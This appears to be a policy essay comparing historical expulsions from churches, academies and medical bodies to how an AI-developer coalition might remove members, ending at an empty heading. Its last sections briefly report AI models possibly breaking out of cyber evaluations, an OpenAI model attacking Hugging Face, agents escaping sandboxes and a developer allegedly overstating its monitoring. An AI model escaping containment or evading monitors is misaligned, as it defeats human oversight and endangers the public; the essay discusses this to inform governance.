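In 303 the Roman emperor Diocletian began a persecution in which officials ordered Christian clergy to surrender their scriptures. Some complied, and other Christians called them *traditores*, "those who handed over". When Caecilian became bishop of Carthage around 311, his opponents objected that a *traditor*, Felix of Abthugni, had helped consecrate him. About 70 bishops from neighbouring Numidia chose a rival, Majorinus. Donatus, who succeeded Majorinus, gave the Donatist movement its name.

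The Donatists believed that a bishop who had betrayed the faith could no longer give valid sacraments. Any man he ordained was therefore not a priest, and any baptism that man performed was invalid, so one bishop's betrayal could undo the standing in the church of thousands of people who had never met him.

In 314, a church council at Arles ordered the removal of clergy who had handed over scriptures to the Roman authorities, but it required proof from public records rather than accusations alone. The men these clergy had ordained kept their offices. An official inquiry soon cleared Felix of Aptunga, a bishop accused of this offence.

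Augustine, the bishop of Hippo, defended this position from the 390s onwards. He held that sacraments belong to Christ and that the priest only delivers them, much as water passing through a stone channel still reaches the garden. He also argued that nobody can see into a priest's conscience, so if baptism depended on the priest's holiness, nobody could be sure of having received it. He answered the Donatists' demand for a pure church by saying that good and bad people would remain mixed together until the Last Judgement, and that splitting the church was a worse fault than sharing it with sinners.

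Augustine also questioned the accusers' own conduct, citing minutes of an earlier meeting at which several Numidian bishops had admitted to surrendering sacred books. If the minutes were genuine, some of the men who condemned Caecilian over Felix's alleged offence had committed the same offence themselves.

An AI coalition that expelled a company would face a smaller version of this problem, because the company might have helped write the coalition's rules and supplied test results that other members relied on. Augustine held that a dishonest priest can perform a valid baptism. By the same reasoning, the coalition could keep the rules, because their authority comes from its procedure rather than from the virtue of those who voted for them. This reasoning doesn't extend to the test results, which may be false if the company was dishonest, so the other members would have to check them again.

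### Quaker disownment

The Religious Society of Friends, or Quakers, used the same penalty for belief and conduct. A local body called a monthly meeting could "disown" a member, which meant declaring that the person no longer belonged. A disowned person could still come to worship.

In 1758 Darby Monthly Meeting in Pennsylvania disowned the botanist John Bartram, who denied that Christ was divine. *John Bartram’s and Peter Collinson’s Differing Views on Native Americans*, from Bartram's Garden, attributes the decision to his departures from Quaker orthodoxy. A member could even be disciplined for taking a Quaker principle too far. Hannah Barnard, a minister from New York State, came to doubt that God had ordered the wars in the Old Testament, a view in keeping with the Society's own pacifism. Quakers in London stopped her preaching there after hearing charges against her in 1800, and her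 home meeting later disowned her.

Benjamin Lay's case is harder to classify. Rowntree's *Benjamin Lay (1681-1759) of Colchester, London, Barbadoes, Philadelphia* draws on the letters that English Quakers wrote about him. Lay interrupted ministers he thought were speaking their own words instead of God's. Other Quakers spoke to him privately, and he sometimes said he hoped to stop, but always started again. A London meeting disowned him in 1720 until he repented.

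He then moved to Colchester and disturbed Anglican, Presbyterian, Independent and Baptist services as well. In 1723 the Quakers there read out a statement saying he did not belong to them, partly because he was damaging their reputation with the other churches. None of these complaints concerned slavery.

Another Colchester meeting accepted him over their objections, and in the early 1730s he went to Barbados and then Pennsylvania. The slavery he saw appalled him, and he began using his old methods against Quaker slaveholders. When a blacksmith threw him out of a Philadelphia meeting, he lay in the gutter until it ended. He once kept a neighbour's six-year-old son at his house all day. When the frantic parents came looking, he told them they now knew how the parents of the girl they held in slavery felt. In 1737 he published a book condemning slaveholders as apostates, people who have abandoned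 the faith.

Abington Monthly Meeting removed Benjamin Lay on 30 January 1738. What The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) calls his "most notorious protest" came that September, so it can't have been the reason. At the Quakers' regional assembly in Burlington, New Jersey, he threw off his coat to reveal a military uniform and a sword. He then stabbed a hollow book containing a bladder of red juice, which splashed the people nearby.

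Sources differ on why the Quakers disowned him. A 2017 statement in Abington Friends Meeting's *Meeting Minutes* says it was for "zealous actions" that members considered disruptive. It adds that at least two of those who led the decision owned slaves and were probably targets of his campaign. Abolition Seminar, a teaching website, says the regional body, Philadelphia Yearly Meeting, disowned him chiefly for the book, which would mean the Quakers punished his accusations as well as his interruptions.

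The conduct charge against Lay is hard to dismiss as a pretext, because London Quakers had already removed him for similar disruption unrelated to slavery. But slaveholders should not have judged a man who was attacking them for holding slaves. A fairer panel might have barred him from other people's services but let him remain a member with a right to publish. John Woolman, a New Jersey Quaker who visited slaveholders and reasoned with them quietly, remained in good standing, and the Yearly Meeting's overseers approved his essay against slavery in 1754. His manner probably helped, though Quaker opinion had also shifted by then.

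In 1758 Philadelphia Yearly Meeting excluded members who bought or sold slaves from its business meetings. In 1776 it told local meetings to disown members who refused to free the people they held, a step Rowntree misdates to 1758. Slaveholding thus became a ground for losing membership 38 years after Abington removed Lay for attacking it. Hardy (2018) reported in *Benjamin Lay ‘undisowned’ by four Meetings* that, by December 2018, successors of all four meetings that had disowned Lay had recognised him as a Friend in spirit.

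The later rule was fairer to the people it affected than Lay's removal had been, because it named a specific act and followed years of visits in which committees urged members to free their slaves. By about 1790 slaveholding had almost disappeared among Quakers. That decline overstates what the threat of disownment achieved, because slaveholders who left the Society were no longer counted, and disowning them did not free their slaves.

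Bartram's case shows another drawback of expelling people for their beliefs. Blakney, in *John and William Bartram*, cites a 1766 letter in which Bartram described six enslaved people he had bought in South Carolina for his son's plantation. Darby could have disciplined him for the purchase under the 1758 rule if it had not already expelled him over a disagreement about Christ.

### Scruples and essential articles

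American Presbyterians tried to limit which beliefs a minister could lose his place for. In the 1720s some of them wanted every minister to subscribe to the Westminster Confession, a detailed statement of doctrine that English and Scottish churchmen had drawn up in the 1640s. Others, led by Jonathan Dickinson, thought no human document should have that authority over a minister's conscience.

Their governing body, the Synod of Philadelphia, settled on a compromise in the Adopting Act of 1729. It worked in steps:

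1. A minister declared his agreement with the Confession in its "essential and necessary articles".
2. If he had a scruple, meaning a conscientious objection to some part, he stated it at the same time.
3. The local presbytery or the Synod judged whether the scruple concerned an essential article.
4. If it did not, they admitted him despite it. If it did, they refused him.

The ministers also promised not to insult colleagues who differed from them on inessential points. That afternoon they went through their own objections. The ones they recorded were to passages that seemed to give governments power over church synods or a right to persecute people for their religion, and they agreed to reject that reading.

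This procedure brings out disagreement at the start, when the member has less reason to hide it, and requires the judges to explain why it matters. If a developer in a standards body declared a required test useless, the other members would have to decide only whether the body could do its work while one member held that view, not whether the view was correct.

The Act was weak because it never listed the essential articles, so the majority could decide what was essential after hearing the objection. In 1735 a commission suspended Samuel Hemphill, a Philadelphia preacher who had accepted the Confession, after finding his sermons unorthodox. The next year the Synod took back some of the freedom it had offered, declaring that it had adopted the Confession without regard to the distinction between essential and inessential articles. An AI coalition could avoid these problems by writing down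 its essential duties in advance and requiring more than a simple majority to add to them.

### Spinoza's ban

On 27 July 1656 the leaders of Amsterdam's Portuguese Jewish congregation expelled Baruch Spinoza, who was 23 and not yet known as a philosopher. The ban condemned his "evil opinions and acts", "abominable heresies" and "monstrous deeds". It said that witnesses had confirmed them in his presence, but did not specify any opinion or deed.

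Historians are still trying to work out the charges. Two men who had met Spinoza told the Spanish Inquisition in 1659 that the congregation had expelled him for views such as the belief that the soul dies with the body. Some historians suggest a financial reason. A few months before the ban, Spinoza had used Dutch law to escape the debts on his father's estate, which may have offended a community that expected its members to settle such matters internally. He may have been expelled for both reasons.

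The vague wording harmed Spinoza and other members as well as the historical record. Spinoza could not refute a charge that named no act, and other members could not tell which opinions were dangerous to hold, so a cautious person would have avoided any that might be. A coalition that expelled a developer for "conduct and statements inconsistent with our values" would create the same uncertainty. The coalition should state each ground separately and specify the act or statement behind it, so that the decision can be judged on the conduct charge alone.

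Besides removing Spinoza, the ban forbade members to speak or write to him, do him a favour, stay under the same roof as him or read anything he wrote. He lost his community and any business he had with it, whereas a disowned Quaker could still sit with his friends at meeting the next week.

### Locke on expulsion

Augustine at first preferred to argue with the Donatists, but he came to support imperial laws against them. He thought fear had made some people reconsider beliefs they had held out of habit. The emperor Honorius fined the Donatists in 412. From the thirteenth century, church courts in Catholic Europe handed condemned heretics to secular rulers, who often burned them.

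John Locke attacked the partnership between church and state in *A Letter Concerning Toleration* (1689). He defined a church as a voluntary society that people join to worship as they think God wishes. Such a society needs rules, and it may expel a member who keeps breaking them after warnings. But Locke argued that expulsion may take away only the benefits of membership. The church must not harm the person's body or property, and the state must not add a penalty. He also held that private individuals must not harm someone's civil interests because that person belongs to another church.

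Locke's main reason was that force cannot produce belief. A frightened person may say the required words, but that is hypocrisy and will not save him. Locke added that rulers disagree about religion, so if each could impose his own, most people would have to follow a false religion. Jonas Proast, an Oxford clergyman, replied in 1690 that force could work indirectly by making people examine arguments they had ignored, much as Augustine had claimed. Locke answered that the penalties fell on all dissenters, including those who had already examined the arguments carefully.

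Under Locke's rule, members of an AI coalition could withdraw their endorsement and a seat at meetings from a company they expelled, but they could not cut off its chips, cloud services or customers because of its opinions. Shared threat information is a harder case because members could withhold it as a benefit of membership, but the company's users could suffer if the company never heard about an attack.

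Locke treated harmful conduct differently. He held that a government could forbid a congregation to sacrifice infants, because killing infants is a crime anywhere, but not to sacrifice a calf that its members could lawfully kill at home. If disease had destroyed most of the cattle, the government could ban all slaughter of calves for a time, even in worship. That ban would be fair because it had a public purpose and applied to everyone. A coalition's safety rule can pass the same test if the coalition can justify it by a danger to the public and enforces it equally, whether or not members believe in the danger.

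### Differences between churches and companies

A church exists partly to hold and teach a doctrine. A bishop who publicly denied the resurrection would be failing at his job, even if he treated his parishioners kindly. A developer's safety work doesn't depend on its opinion of the risk in the same way, so this reason for expelling heretics doesn't apply to a standards body.

Companies can also do far more harm to outsiders. Locke could tolerate religious error because he thought a neighbour who was wrong about the way to heaven hurt only himself. But a developer that misjudges a model's abilities may endanger millions of people who never agreed to the risk. This is a good reason for stricter rules on conduct, and for laws that still bind a company after it is expelled.

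It is a weaker reason to police opinions, though Locke himself did so when he refused to tolerate atheists. He argued that people who did not fear God could not be trusted to keep their promises. He was predicting conduct from belief, and he offered no evidence that atheists broke their word more often than Christians. A coalition can instead audit a sceptical company to check whether it keeps its promises.

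## Scientific academies and professions

Scientific academies and medical associations have a stronger claim than churches to expel a member for being wrong, because they can often test the member's opinion against evidence. Yet the National Academy of Sciences has removed members only for misconduct. The American Medical Association did exclude people for their doctrines, and a federal court eventually ruled that its campaign against chiropractors was illegal.

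### Removals from the US National Academy of Sciences

Election to the National Academy of Sciences is among the highest honours in American research, and until 2019 it lasted for life. After campaigners asked the Academy to remove sexual harassers, a spokesperson said its bylaws had no provision for rescinding membership "for any reason", according to The Scientist's *Petition Asks National Academy of Sciences to Boot Sexual Harassers*.

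Members changed the bylaws in 2019. Of those who voted, 84% approved, though the Academy did not disclose the turnout, as University of Michigan's *National Academy of Sciences to allow expulsion of harassers* notes. The grounds listed in Physics Today's *NAS adopts policy to expel sexual harassers* (2019) are harassment, bullying, discrimination, scientific misconduct and other "egregious violations" of the Academy's code of conduct. The procedure has four steps:

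1. Anyone may complain, including people outside the Academy, according to BuzzFeed News' *This Elite Science Group Finally Has A Way To Expel Members*.
2. The complainant must show that a body with authority over the matter, usually an employer, journal or funder, has already investigated it. Under the rules in the National Academy of Sciences' *Conduct Review Outcomes*, the Academy investigates only internal matters itself.
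3. A review committee makes a recommendation to the Academy's 17-member Council.
4. The Council may suspend or rescind membership by a two-thirds vote, under the National Academy of Sciences' *Bylaws* (2024).

Nobody used the rule for over a year. According to *National Academy of Sciences expels scientist* (2021), a French scientist who had read news reports complained in autumn 2020 about four members whose institutions had investigated them for sexual harassment. On 24 May 2021, the Council removed one of the four, Geoffrey Marcy, an astronomer who had helped pioneer the search for planets around other stars. BuzzFeed News had reported in 2015 that the University of California, Berkeley, found he had sexually harassed students between 2001 and 2010.

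The geneticist Francisco Ayala, who had left the University of California, Irvine, in 2018 after it found that he had sexually harassed women there, lost his membership a month after Marcy. The Council removed a third member, the archaeologist Luis Jaime Castillo Butters, that August. Offord reports in *NAS Considers Expulsion of Two Scientists for Sexual Harassment* that Castillo Butters later sued the Academy and its president for defamation.

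None of these removals concerned the quality of the men's research. The case for expelling members for personal misconduct is that harassment damages science itself, rather than merely embarrassing an academy. Several former students who accused Marcy said his behaviour was part of the reason they left the field, years before the public knew about it.

The argument is weaker for an AI coalition, whose members are companies. An executive who harasses employees does serious harm, but expelling the company would not protect them. The coalition could bar the executive from its meetings and ask the company to send someone else. The Academy imposed a similarly limited penalty in 2022, when it barred the ecologist Jane Lubchenco from its publications, programmes and honours for five years but did not expel her. She had edited a paper for its journal that her brother-in-law had co-written.

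Because the Academy relies on outside findings, it does not have to gather evidence against its own members. This also protects members whose employers never investigate them. AI developers have no employer above them, so a coalition with this rule would need a court, a regulator or a government testing body to make the finding.

### Peter Duesberg's claims about HIV

The Academy elected Peter Duesberg, a molecular biologist at Berkeley, in 1986 for his research on viruses and cancer genes. The next year he began to argue that HIV was harmless. He blamed AIDS on recreational drugs and later also on AZT, an early treatment for HIV. Other researchers rejected his claims because people who had caught HIV from blood transfusions developed AIDS without using such drugs, and because medicines that suppressed the virus kept patients alive.

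The Academy responded to his claims but did not expel him. In 1988, a committee of its medical branch concluded that the evidence for HIV as the cause of AIDS was "scientifically conclusive". The Academy's journal still published his opposing case in 1989.

Duesberg's long membership is weaker evidence of tolerance than it seems, because the Academy had no power to expel anyone for most of that time. After 2019 it had the power but no obvious ground for expelling him, since its code forbids falsifying data, which is different from honestly misinterpreting it. A complaint would also have needed a finding by an outside body. Berkeley had investigated Duesberg over a 2009 paper that disputed the number of AIDS deaths in South Africa, but it closed the case in 2010 for lack of evidence to justify discipline. The Academy's published sanctions do not include him.

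Critics can argue that Duesberg's claims did harm. In 2000 South Africa's president, Thabo Mbeki, appointed him to an advisory panel on AIDS, and Mbeki's government delayed the use of HIV drugs in public hospitals. Pride Chigwedere and colleagues at Harvard estimated in 2008 that the delay had led to more than 330,000 deaths.

Duesberg's membership of the Academy gave his opinion extra authority, which expulsion might have reduced. But the panel also included mainstream scientists who told Mbeki that HIV caused AIDS, and his government still held back the drugs. Expelling Duesberg probably would not have changed the policy, and his supporters might have cited his expulsion as proof that the establishment was silencing him.

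### The Royal Society and Elon Musk

The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, elected Elon Musk a fellow in 2018 for his work on rockets and electric cars. Musk also owns xAI and the social media platform X.

In August 2024, 74 fellows wrote to the Society's president, Adrian Smith, asking whether Musk was "a fit and proper person" to hold the honour. They said he had used X to inflame racist violence in Britain that summer. The Society's Council consulted a lawyer, who advised that Musk had not broken its code of conduct.

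Dorothy Bishop, an Oxford psychologist who had signed the letter, resigned that November. She blogs as deevybee, and in *Why I have resigned from Royal Society* (2024) she matched her complaints to clauses of the code:

- Fellows must treat everyone in science with courtesy and must not harass them. In 2022 Musk had posted "My pronouns are Prosecute/Fauci", aimed at Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease scientist. Bishop argued that the post put Fauci at further risk.
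- Fellows must not undermine the Society's mission or bring it into disrepute. Bishop cited posts by Musk that encouraged doubts about vaccines, and his playing down of climate change.
- Fellows must carry out research to the highest standards. She cited allegations about animal deaths at Neuralink, Musk's brain implant company, and its failure to enter its first human trial in the usual public register.

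The Neuralink complaint is the least like a dispute about opinion, because an investigator could check records of the animals and the trial. It received much less attention than the posts.

Pressure grew after Musk joined Donald Trump's administration to cut government spending. Curry's *An open letter to the President of the Royal Society* (2025) asked the Society to defend its values, and almost 3,500 people eventually signed it. The biologist Andrew Millar resigned in February 2025, blaming the Society's "inability to take proportionate action" (quoted in Fortune's *Elon Musk faces exile from 365 year old Royal Society*, 2025). More than 150 fellows met on 3 March. The Royal Society (2025) promised in a statement afterwards to do more to advocate for science.

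Later that month, Smith told fellows that Musk would not face an investigation. The Council thought that judging fellows' "views and actions", especially political ones, could do "more harm than good", according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society condemned over inaction on Elon Musk fellowship*. Paul Nurse, who was due to succeed Smith, wrote to Musk suggesting that he resign, but got no answer. In June the chemist Andrea Sella protested by returning a prize the Society had given him in 2014, as Curry described in *Conduct Unbecoming* (2025).

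The Council considered Musk again after he spoke by video to an anti-immigration rally in London in September 2025. He told the crowd that "violence is coming to you" and "you either fight back or you die", according to Times Higher Education's *Royal Society will not expel Musk over anti-immigration comments* (2025). The Council again declined to start proceedings. In *A statement from the President of the Royal Society*, Smith (2025) explained that policing fellows' political opinions was not the Society's role. He also criticised the speech by name as an example of "the language of violence".

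By January 2026 Nurse was president, and xAI's chatbot Grok had produced sexualised images of real people, including children. Nurse called the images "a disgrace" in a Financial Times interview but said the Society should expel fellows only if their science was "faulty or fraudulent or highly defective" (reproduced in Curry, *Critique of comments by the President of the Royal Society*, 2026). The Astronomer Royal, Michele Dougherty, also backed keeping Musk, because the spaceflight work that had earned him the fellowship still stood (Henrys, *Astronomer Royal defends decision to keep Elon Musk as Royal Society fellow*). In *A year of inaction* (February 2026), Curry wrote that the Society had still done nothing meaningful, and it is not known to have disciplined Musk since.

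Nurse's standard does not match the Royal Society's *Code of Conduct and Disciplinary Regulations*. It is stricter on faulty science, because the code does not count honest scientific error as misconduct. Faulty science alone would therefore not be grounds for expulsion. The standard is also more lenient, because the regulations cover harassment and crimes that lead to at least three months in prison, however good the offender's science is.

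### Why the two sides disagreed about what Musk had done

Musk's critics judged his statements by their effects, while the Council judged them by their subject matter. A post calling for Fauci's prosecution is a political opinion about a public official, but it may also expose Fauci, a scientist, to threats from some of Musk's millions of followers. Because the post can be both, calling it "conduct" or "opinion" does not settle whether to punish Musk for it.

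The Society's rules did not settle the question either. They define misconduct as behaviour that the Council, using its "reasonable discretion", considers seriously harmful to the Society's reputation or interests, which can include a fellow's personal statements. The Council could therefore have proceeded against Musk or left him alone without breaking the rules. Unwritten habits may decide such cases. *Formal Rule by Informal Code* (Bailey, 2026) argues that, to protect their prestige, India's three science academies relied mainly on informal codes between 1970 and 2000, including when they removed fellows.

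Curry tried to put the charge on firmer ground by setting aside complaints that looked partisan. In *A year of inaction* he concentrated on three things Musk had done:

- He had removed the teams that countered deceptive posts on X and changed its algorithm to promote his own.
- He had led chaotic and sometimes unlawful cuts to US research agencies.
- He had boasted of cutting off funds to USAID, the American foreign aid agency, a decision that Curry linked to tens of thousands of deaths.

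These are acts, but the last two are also government policy. Nurse asked what the Society would do if Patrick Vallance, a fellow who had become Britain's science minister, oversaw cuts to research. Curry replied that elected governments may set budgets and that he objected to the chaotic, evidence-free way Musk had made the cuts. The difference is real, but to apply it the Society would have to judge how well a government had carried out its programme. Unlawful cuts would be easier to judge if a court had ruled on them.

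A columnist defending the Council in The Spectator's *No sacred cows* also suggested that Musk might sue for discrimination if the Society excluded him for his political views.

The Council was sensible to be cautious in judging the statements about immigration and climate policy. It had less reason for caution with the allegations about harassment and Neuralink, which an investigator could have examined without judging whether Musk's politics were acceptable. The Council treated the complaints as one dispute about political views and so left the factual ones unanswered. A coalition could publicly criticise an executive's statements without removing the company, much as Smith criticised Musk after the rally.

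### The American Medical Association and homeopathy

Doctors founded the American Medical Association (AMA) in 1847 and adopted a code of ethics the same year. The code barred members from consulting with anyone whose practice rested on an "exclusive dogma" and who rejected the profession's accumulated experience. In a consultation, doctors examined a patient together and agreed on treatment, so the rule cut such practitioners off from colleagues' help with difficult cases.

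Its main target was homeopathy. Samuel Hahnemann, a German physician, had taught that a substance causing certain symptoms in a healthy person would cure them in a sick one, and that diluting the substance made it more powerful. Many homeopaths had ordinary medical degrees, and some belonged to the same local societies as their critics.

The rule spread from homeopaths to doctors who merely dealt with them. In *The Social Transformation of American Medicine* (1982), the sociologist Paul Starr describes a Connecticut doctor whose society expelled him for consulting his wife, a homeopath. A New York doctor lost his membership for buying milk sugar from a homeopathic pharmacy.

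In the early 1870s, under pressure from the American Medical Association, the Massachusetts Medical Society put several homeopathic members on trial. It charged them with "conduct unbecoming" a physician for practising according to an exclusive theory. The society expelled them in 1873 without having to show that any of them had injured a patient.

Some orthodox doctors thought the ban did more harm than good. New York's state medical society voted in 1882 to let members consult any legally qualified practitioner, and the AMA responded by refusing to seat its delegates. The AMA dropped the ban in 1903. It still objected to doctors who advertised themselves as followers of a sect, but homeopaths who gave up the label could join.

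### The boycott of chiropractors

Chiropractic began in Iowa in 1895, when Daniel David Palmer claimed that misaligned bones in the spine caused most disease. In 1963 the American Medical Association (AMA) set up a Committee on Quackery, which later described its goals as the "containment" and ultimately the "elimination" of chiropractic. The AMA declared chiropractic an "unscientific cult" in 1966. The AMA's ethical rules already forbade doctors to associate professionally with anyone whose methods lacked a scientific basis. Doctors who followed these rules would not refer patients to chiropractors, accept patients from them or teach at their colleges.

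Chester Wilk and other chiropractors sued in 1976, arguing that the AMA and its members had illegally agreed to shut out competitors. A jury sided with the AMA in 1981, but an appeals court ordered a new trial two years later because the judge had misdirected the jury. It also said the AMA could defend itself by proving four things about its concern for scientific patient care:

1. The concern was genuine.
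2. It was objectively reasonable.
3. It was the main motive for the boycott.
4. The AMA could not have met it adequately in a way that restricted competition less.

Judge Susan Getzendanner ruled in 1987 that the AMA had broken the Sherman Act, the main US law against agreements that restrain trade. The AMA had proved the first and third points but not the other two. Its concern had not been reasonable for the whole boycott (1966 to 1980), because witnesses for both sides testified that some chiropractic treatment worked, and the AMA itself knew the field had begun to change in the early 1970s. The AMA also offered no evidence that it had tried to educate the public and failed, or that it lacked the means to try.

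The judge ordered the AMA not to interfere with its members' individual decisions about working with chiropractors. Doctors could still refuse to refer patients to chiropractors. The appeals court upheld her judgment in 1990.

Getzendanner thought only a properly controlled study could show whether chiropractic was scientifically valid, and she did not rule that it was. The AMA lost even though she believed it was mainly trying to protect patients, so a group of companies that cut off a rival could not rely on good intentions alone as a defense.

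### Whether rules on treatment would have protected patients

The best argument for excluding practitioners because of their doctrine is that false medical beliefs injure people. Someone who thinks disease begins in the spine may manipulate the back of a patient whose pain comes from a tumour. The patient can't judge the theory, and it looks sound if a respected doctor is willing to consult with its followers. And no one can write a rule against every mistake a false theory might cause.

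Choosing alternative medicine over standard cancer treatment is dangerous. In 2018 Skyler Johnson and colleagues compared 281 American patients who had chosen alternative medicine alone for curable cancers with 560 similar patients who had standard treatment. The first group died at about two and a half times the rate of the second. But the study measured the effect of the treatment patients received, not the effect of their practitioners' beliefs. Requiring practitioners to refer anyone with signs of cancer to a specialist would address that harm directly. Unlike a ban on homeopaths, it would also apply to an orthodox doctor who ignored the signs.

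Rules on treatment would have worked less well in 1847, when orthodox doctors were still bleeding patients and dosing them with mercury compounds. Homeopathic medicines were often too diluted to have any effect, so some patients were probably safer with a homeopath. An AMA rule on proper treatment might have required bleeding, but doctors could have corrected the rule by comparing patients' outcomes. The ban on consultation made that comparison harder by keeping doctors away from their rivals' cases.

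By the 1960s doctors knew much more. The AMA could have advised its members to refer patients with back pain to chiropractors, but not patients with diabetes, and published warnings about specific claims. It could not require chiropractors, who were not its members, to refer patients to doctors when needed, but the states that licensed them could. A chiropractor who thought this requirement pointless might still overlook warning signs, and a regulator would often find out only after a patient had been hurt.

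In the late nineteenth century, some American states dealt with part of that problem by making orthodox doctors and homeopaths pass the same licensing tests in subjects such as anatomy and physiology, while letting each school examine its own candidates on treatment. Candidates had to show knowledge of the body without having to renounce their theory of medicine.

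## Cases where a view and an act are hard to separate

AI coalitions won't always be able to separate opinion from conduct as easily as licensing boards did with homeopaths. An anatomy exam let the boards check what a homeopath knew without asking him to give up homeopathy. In a coalition, a company may skip a required test because it thinks the test is pointless, or break a rule by saying something. It may also obey the rules while campaigning against them. A coalition that wants to expel a critic may look for a rule violation to use as grounds.

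Two tests can help to sort these cases. Both are original proposals, made here, and no coalition is known to use either:

- **The compliance test:** could the member hold its view and still meet every rule? If so, the coalition can enforce the rules and leave the view alone. If not, at least one of the rules works as a belief requirement.
- **The equal-treatment test:** would the coalition remove a member that shared the majority's view for the same act? If not, the view is the real reason for the removal.

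### Skipping a required test

Whether a skipped test counts as a breach can depend on how the coalition words its rule. Anthropic halted its cyber evaluations in July 2026 after learning that its models might have broken out of them. The halt would have breached a rule requiring such tests every month, even though Anthropic stopped because the tests had become dangerous. If the rule instead barred releasing a model before testing it, Anthropic could have stopped testing as long as it held back the model.

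The second wording also suits a developer that considers the test useless. The developer can say so and decline to run it, but can't release the model in the meantime. It accepts a delay, and nobody else bears the risk that it is wrong about the test. The rule doesn't cover training and internal use, when a model can also do harm, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face. A coalition would need separate rules for those stages.

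### Nestlé and the palm oil roundtable

The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil brings together growers, traders, food companies, banks and campaign groups, and it certifies oil that meets its environmental and social standards. Members that buy palm oil must report their progress each year, with a dated plan for moving to certified oil.

Nestlé, the Swiss food company, filed no report for 2016, and its report for 2017 lacked the plan. In June 2018 the roundtable suspended it for breaching the members' code of conduct, so Nestlé could no longer claim the roundtable's certification for its products. Nestlé replied that it shared the roundtable's aims but preferred to pursue them by tracing its oil back to particular mills and plantations and working with the suppliers there, rather than relying on certificates. Under one of the roundtable's schemes, a company could buy credits from certified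 growers without using any of their oil.

The roundtable reinstated Nestlé within weeks, after the company filed the missing information and a plan to use only certified oil by 2023.

Nestlé could have filed a report for 2016 despite its opinion of certificates, and could have used the report to explain its objection. The missing plan is a harder case, because a company that distrusts certificates can supply such a plan only by promising to buy more certified oil. But buying oil is still an act, and Nestlé eventually promised to do it without having to praise the system. Under the compliance test, then, the roundtable was enforcing a rule rather than an opinion.

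The suspension also appears to satisfy the equal-treatment test. The roundtable had already suspended or removed smaller companies for failing to report, so Nestlé's criticism was probably not the reason for its suspension.

### Soviet psychiatry

Soviet psychiatrists used diagnoses of mental illness to confine political dissidents in hospitals. Andrei Snezhnevsky, the country's most influential psychiatrist, taught that schizophrenia could develop so slowly that a patient showed few obvious symptoms for years. His followers called this form "sluggish schizophrenia" and counted "delusions of reformism" among its signs. A person arrested for criticising the government could therefore receive the diagnosis because of that criticism. Courts sent many of these people to psychiatric hospitals with no fixed term.

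The dissident Vladimir Bukovsky sent records of such cases to Western psychiatrists in 1971. The World Psychiatric Association, a federation of national psychiatric societies, took no action at its congress that year. At the next congress, in Honolulu in 1977, members condemned the Soviet abuse by 90 votes to 88 and adopted an ethical code against compulsory treatment of people who were not mentally ill. The association later set up a committee to review complaints, but the Soviet society refused to cooperate with it.

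By early 1983 several societies, including the British and American ones, were pressing for the Soviet society to be suspended or expelled. The Soviet society resigned that January, months before the members could vote at their congress in Vienna, and called the accusations political slander. The congress said it would welcome the society back but first expected evidence that the abuse was declining.

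In 1989 an American delegation examined 27 current and former psychiatric patients in the Soviet Union and found no mental disorder in about half of them. The World Psychiatric Association readmitted Soviet psychiatrists that October, after their representatives acknowledged that political abuse of psychiatry had taken place.

The doctrine alone was not a sufficient reason for expulsion. A World Health Organization study published in 1973 compared diagnoses in nine countries and found that psychiatrists in both Moscow and Washington used a broader definition of schizophrenia than those in the other seven centres. Open protest was so dangerous in Soviet society that it could look like a symptom, and the American psychiatrist Walter Reich, who interviewed Soviet colleagues, thought some of them sincerely believed that the dissidents were ill.

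The compliance test is hard to apply when people sincerely believe they are complying. A Soviet psychiatrist who held Snezhnevsky's theory could believe that he was obeying the ban on treating healthy people, because under the theory his patients weren't healthy. Applying the ban required deciding who was healthy, which was the question in dispute. A coalition would have the same problem if it told developers not to release "dangerous" models, since a developer that saw no danger could release any model and believe it had complied. Requiring an outside evaluator to examine the model first would avoid this, much as the American delegation examined patients itself.

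Other evidence of abuse did not depend on settling what schizophrenia is. Patients often entered hospital after a political arrest, and doctors pressed some of them to renounce their opinions before release. The authorities sent the psychiatrist Semyon Gluzman to a labour camp for helping write a 1971 report that found a well-known dissident sane. Even someone who accepted the broad definition of schizophrenia could object to what these officials and doctors did.

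The equal-treatment test would require a comparison with a psychiatric society that confined critics under a different theory. The nearest example is China, where psychiatrists confined followers of the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. In 2004 the World Psychiatric Association accepted the Chinese society's explanation that some doctors had misdiagnosed patients because of poor training, and did not expel it. This may show uneven treatment, though it may also reflect the Chinese society's greater willingness to discuss the complaints, a difference in conduct that would justify treating it differently.

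### False safety claims and leaks

Some statements break a rule directly. If a developer tells its partners that it monitored every test when its own logs show it didn't, the statement is a breach, just as a false entry in a company's accounts is. A claim that AI is unlikely to cause a disaster is different, because nobody has records that could prove it false.

Many safety claims are hard to classify as either a view or an act. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure sandboxes, while failing to follow its own internal policies. No court is known to have ruled on these allegations.

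Calling a sandbox "secure" is partly a matter of opinion, unlike the factual question of whether OpenAI ran its monitors. A company may honestly overestimate its defences. A coalition could treat such a claim as a breach if the company already had evidence against it, such as an unresolved report that agents had escaped. The coalition would do better to have members state what they did, for example how many test runs they monitored, and leave adjectives such as "robust" out of their commitments.

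OpenAI's spokesman said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). This objection about equal treatment would be fair if the state had sued only because OpenAI's models misbehaved. But the state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public, and on that charge OpenAI should be compared with companies that gave similar assurances and did not keep them, whether or not those companies had break-ins.

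Leaks can be harder to judge. Suppose a developer learns through a coalition's threat exchange that a rival's model will help users make a biological weapon, and that the rival has not fixed the flaw. The developer publishes the flaw because it believes the public should know. It has broken a promise of confidentiality, possibly for a good reason, and it may also have shown attackers how to misuse the model.

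Under the compliance test, this developer could have held its view and kept its promise only if it had somewhere else to take the warning. A confidentiality rule should therefore let members report urgent dangers to the authorities and to the people at risk, so that no member has to choose between obeying the rule and preventing harm.

Applying the equal-treatment test means checking how the coalition has treated leaks that please the majority. If members regularly leak confidential results to reporters that make the industry look safe, and the coalition does nothing, it can't fairly expel a member for leaking a result that makes the industry look dangerous.

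### Lobbying against the coalition's rules

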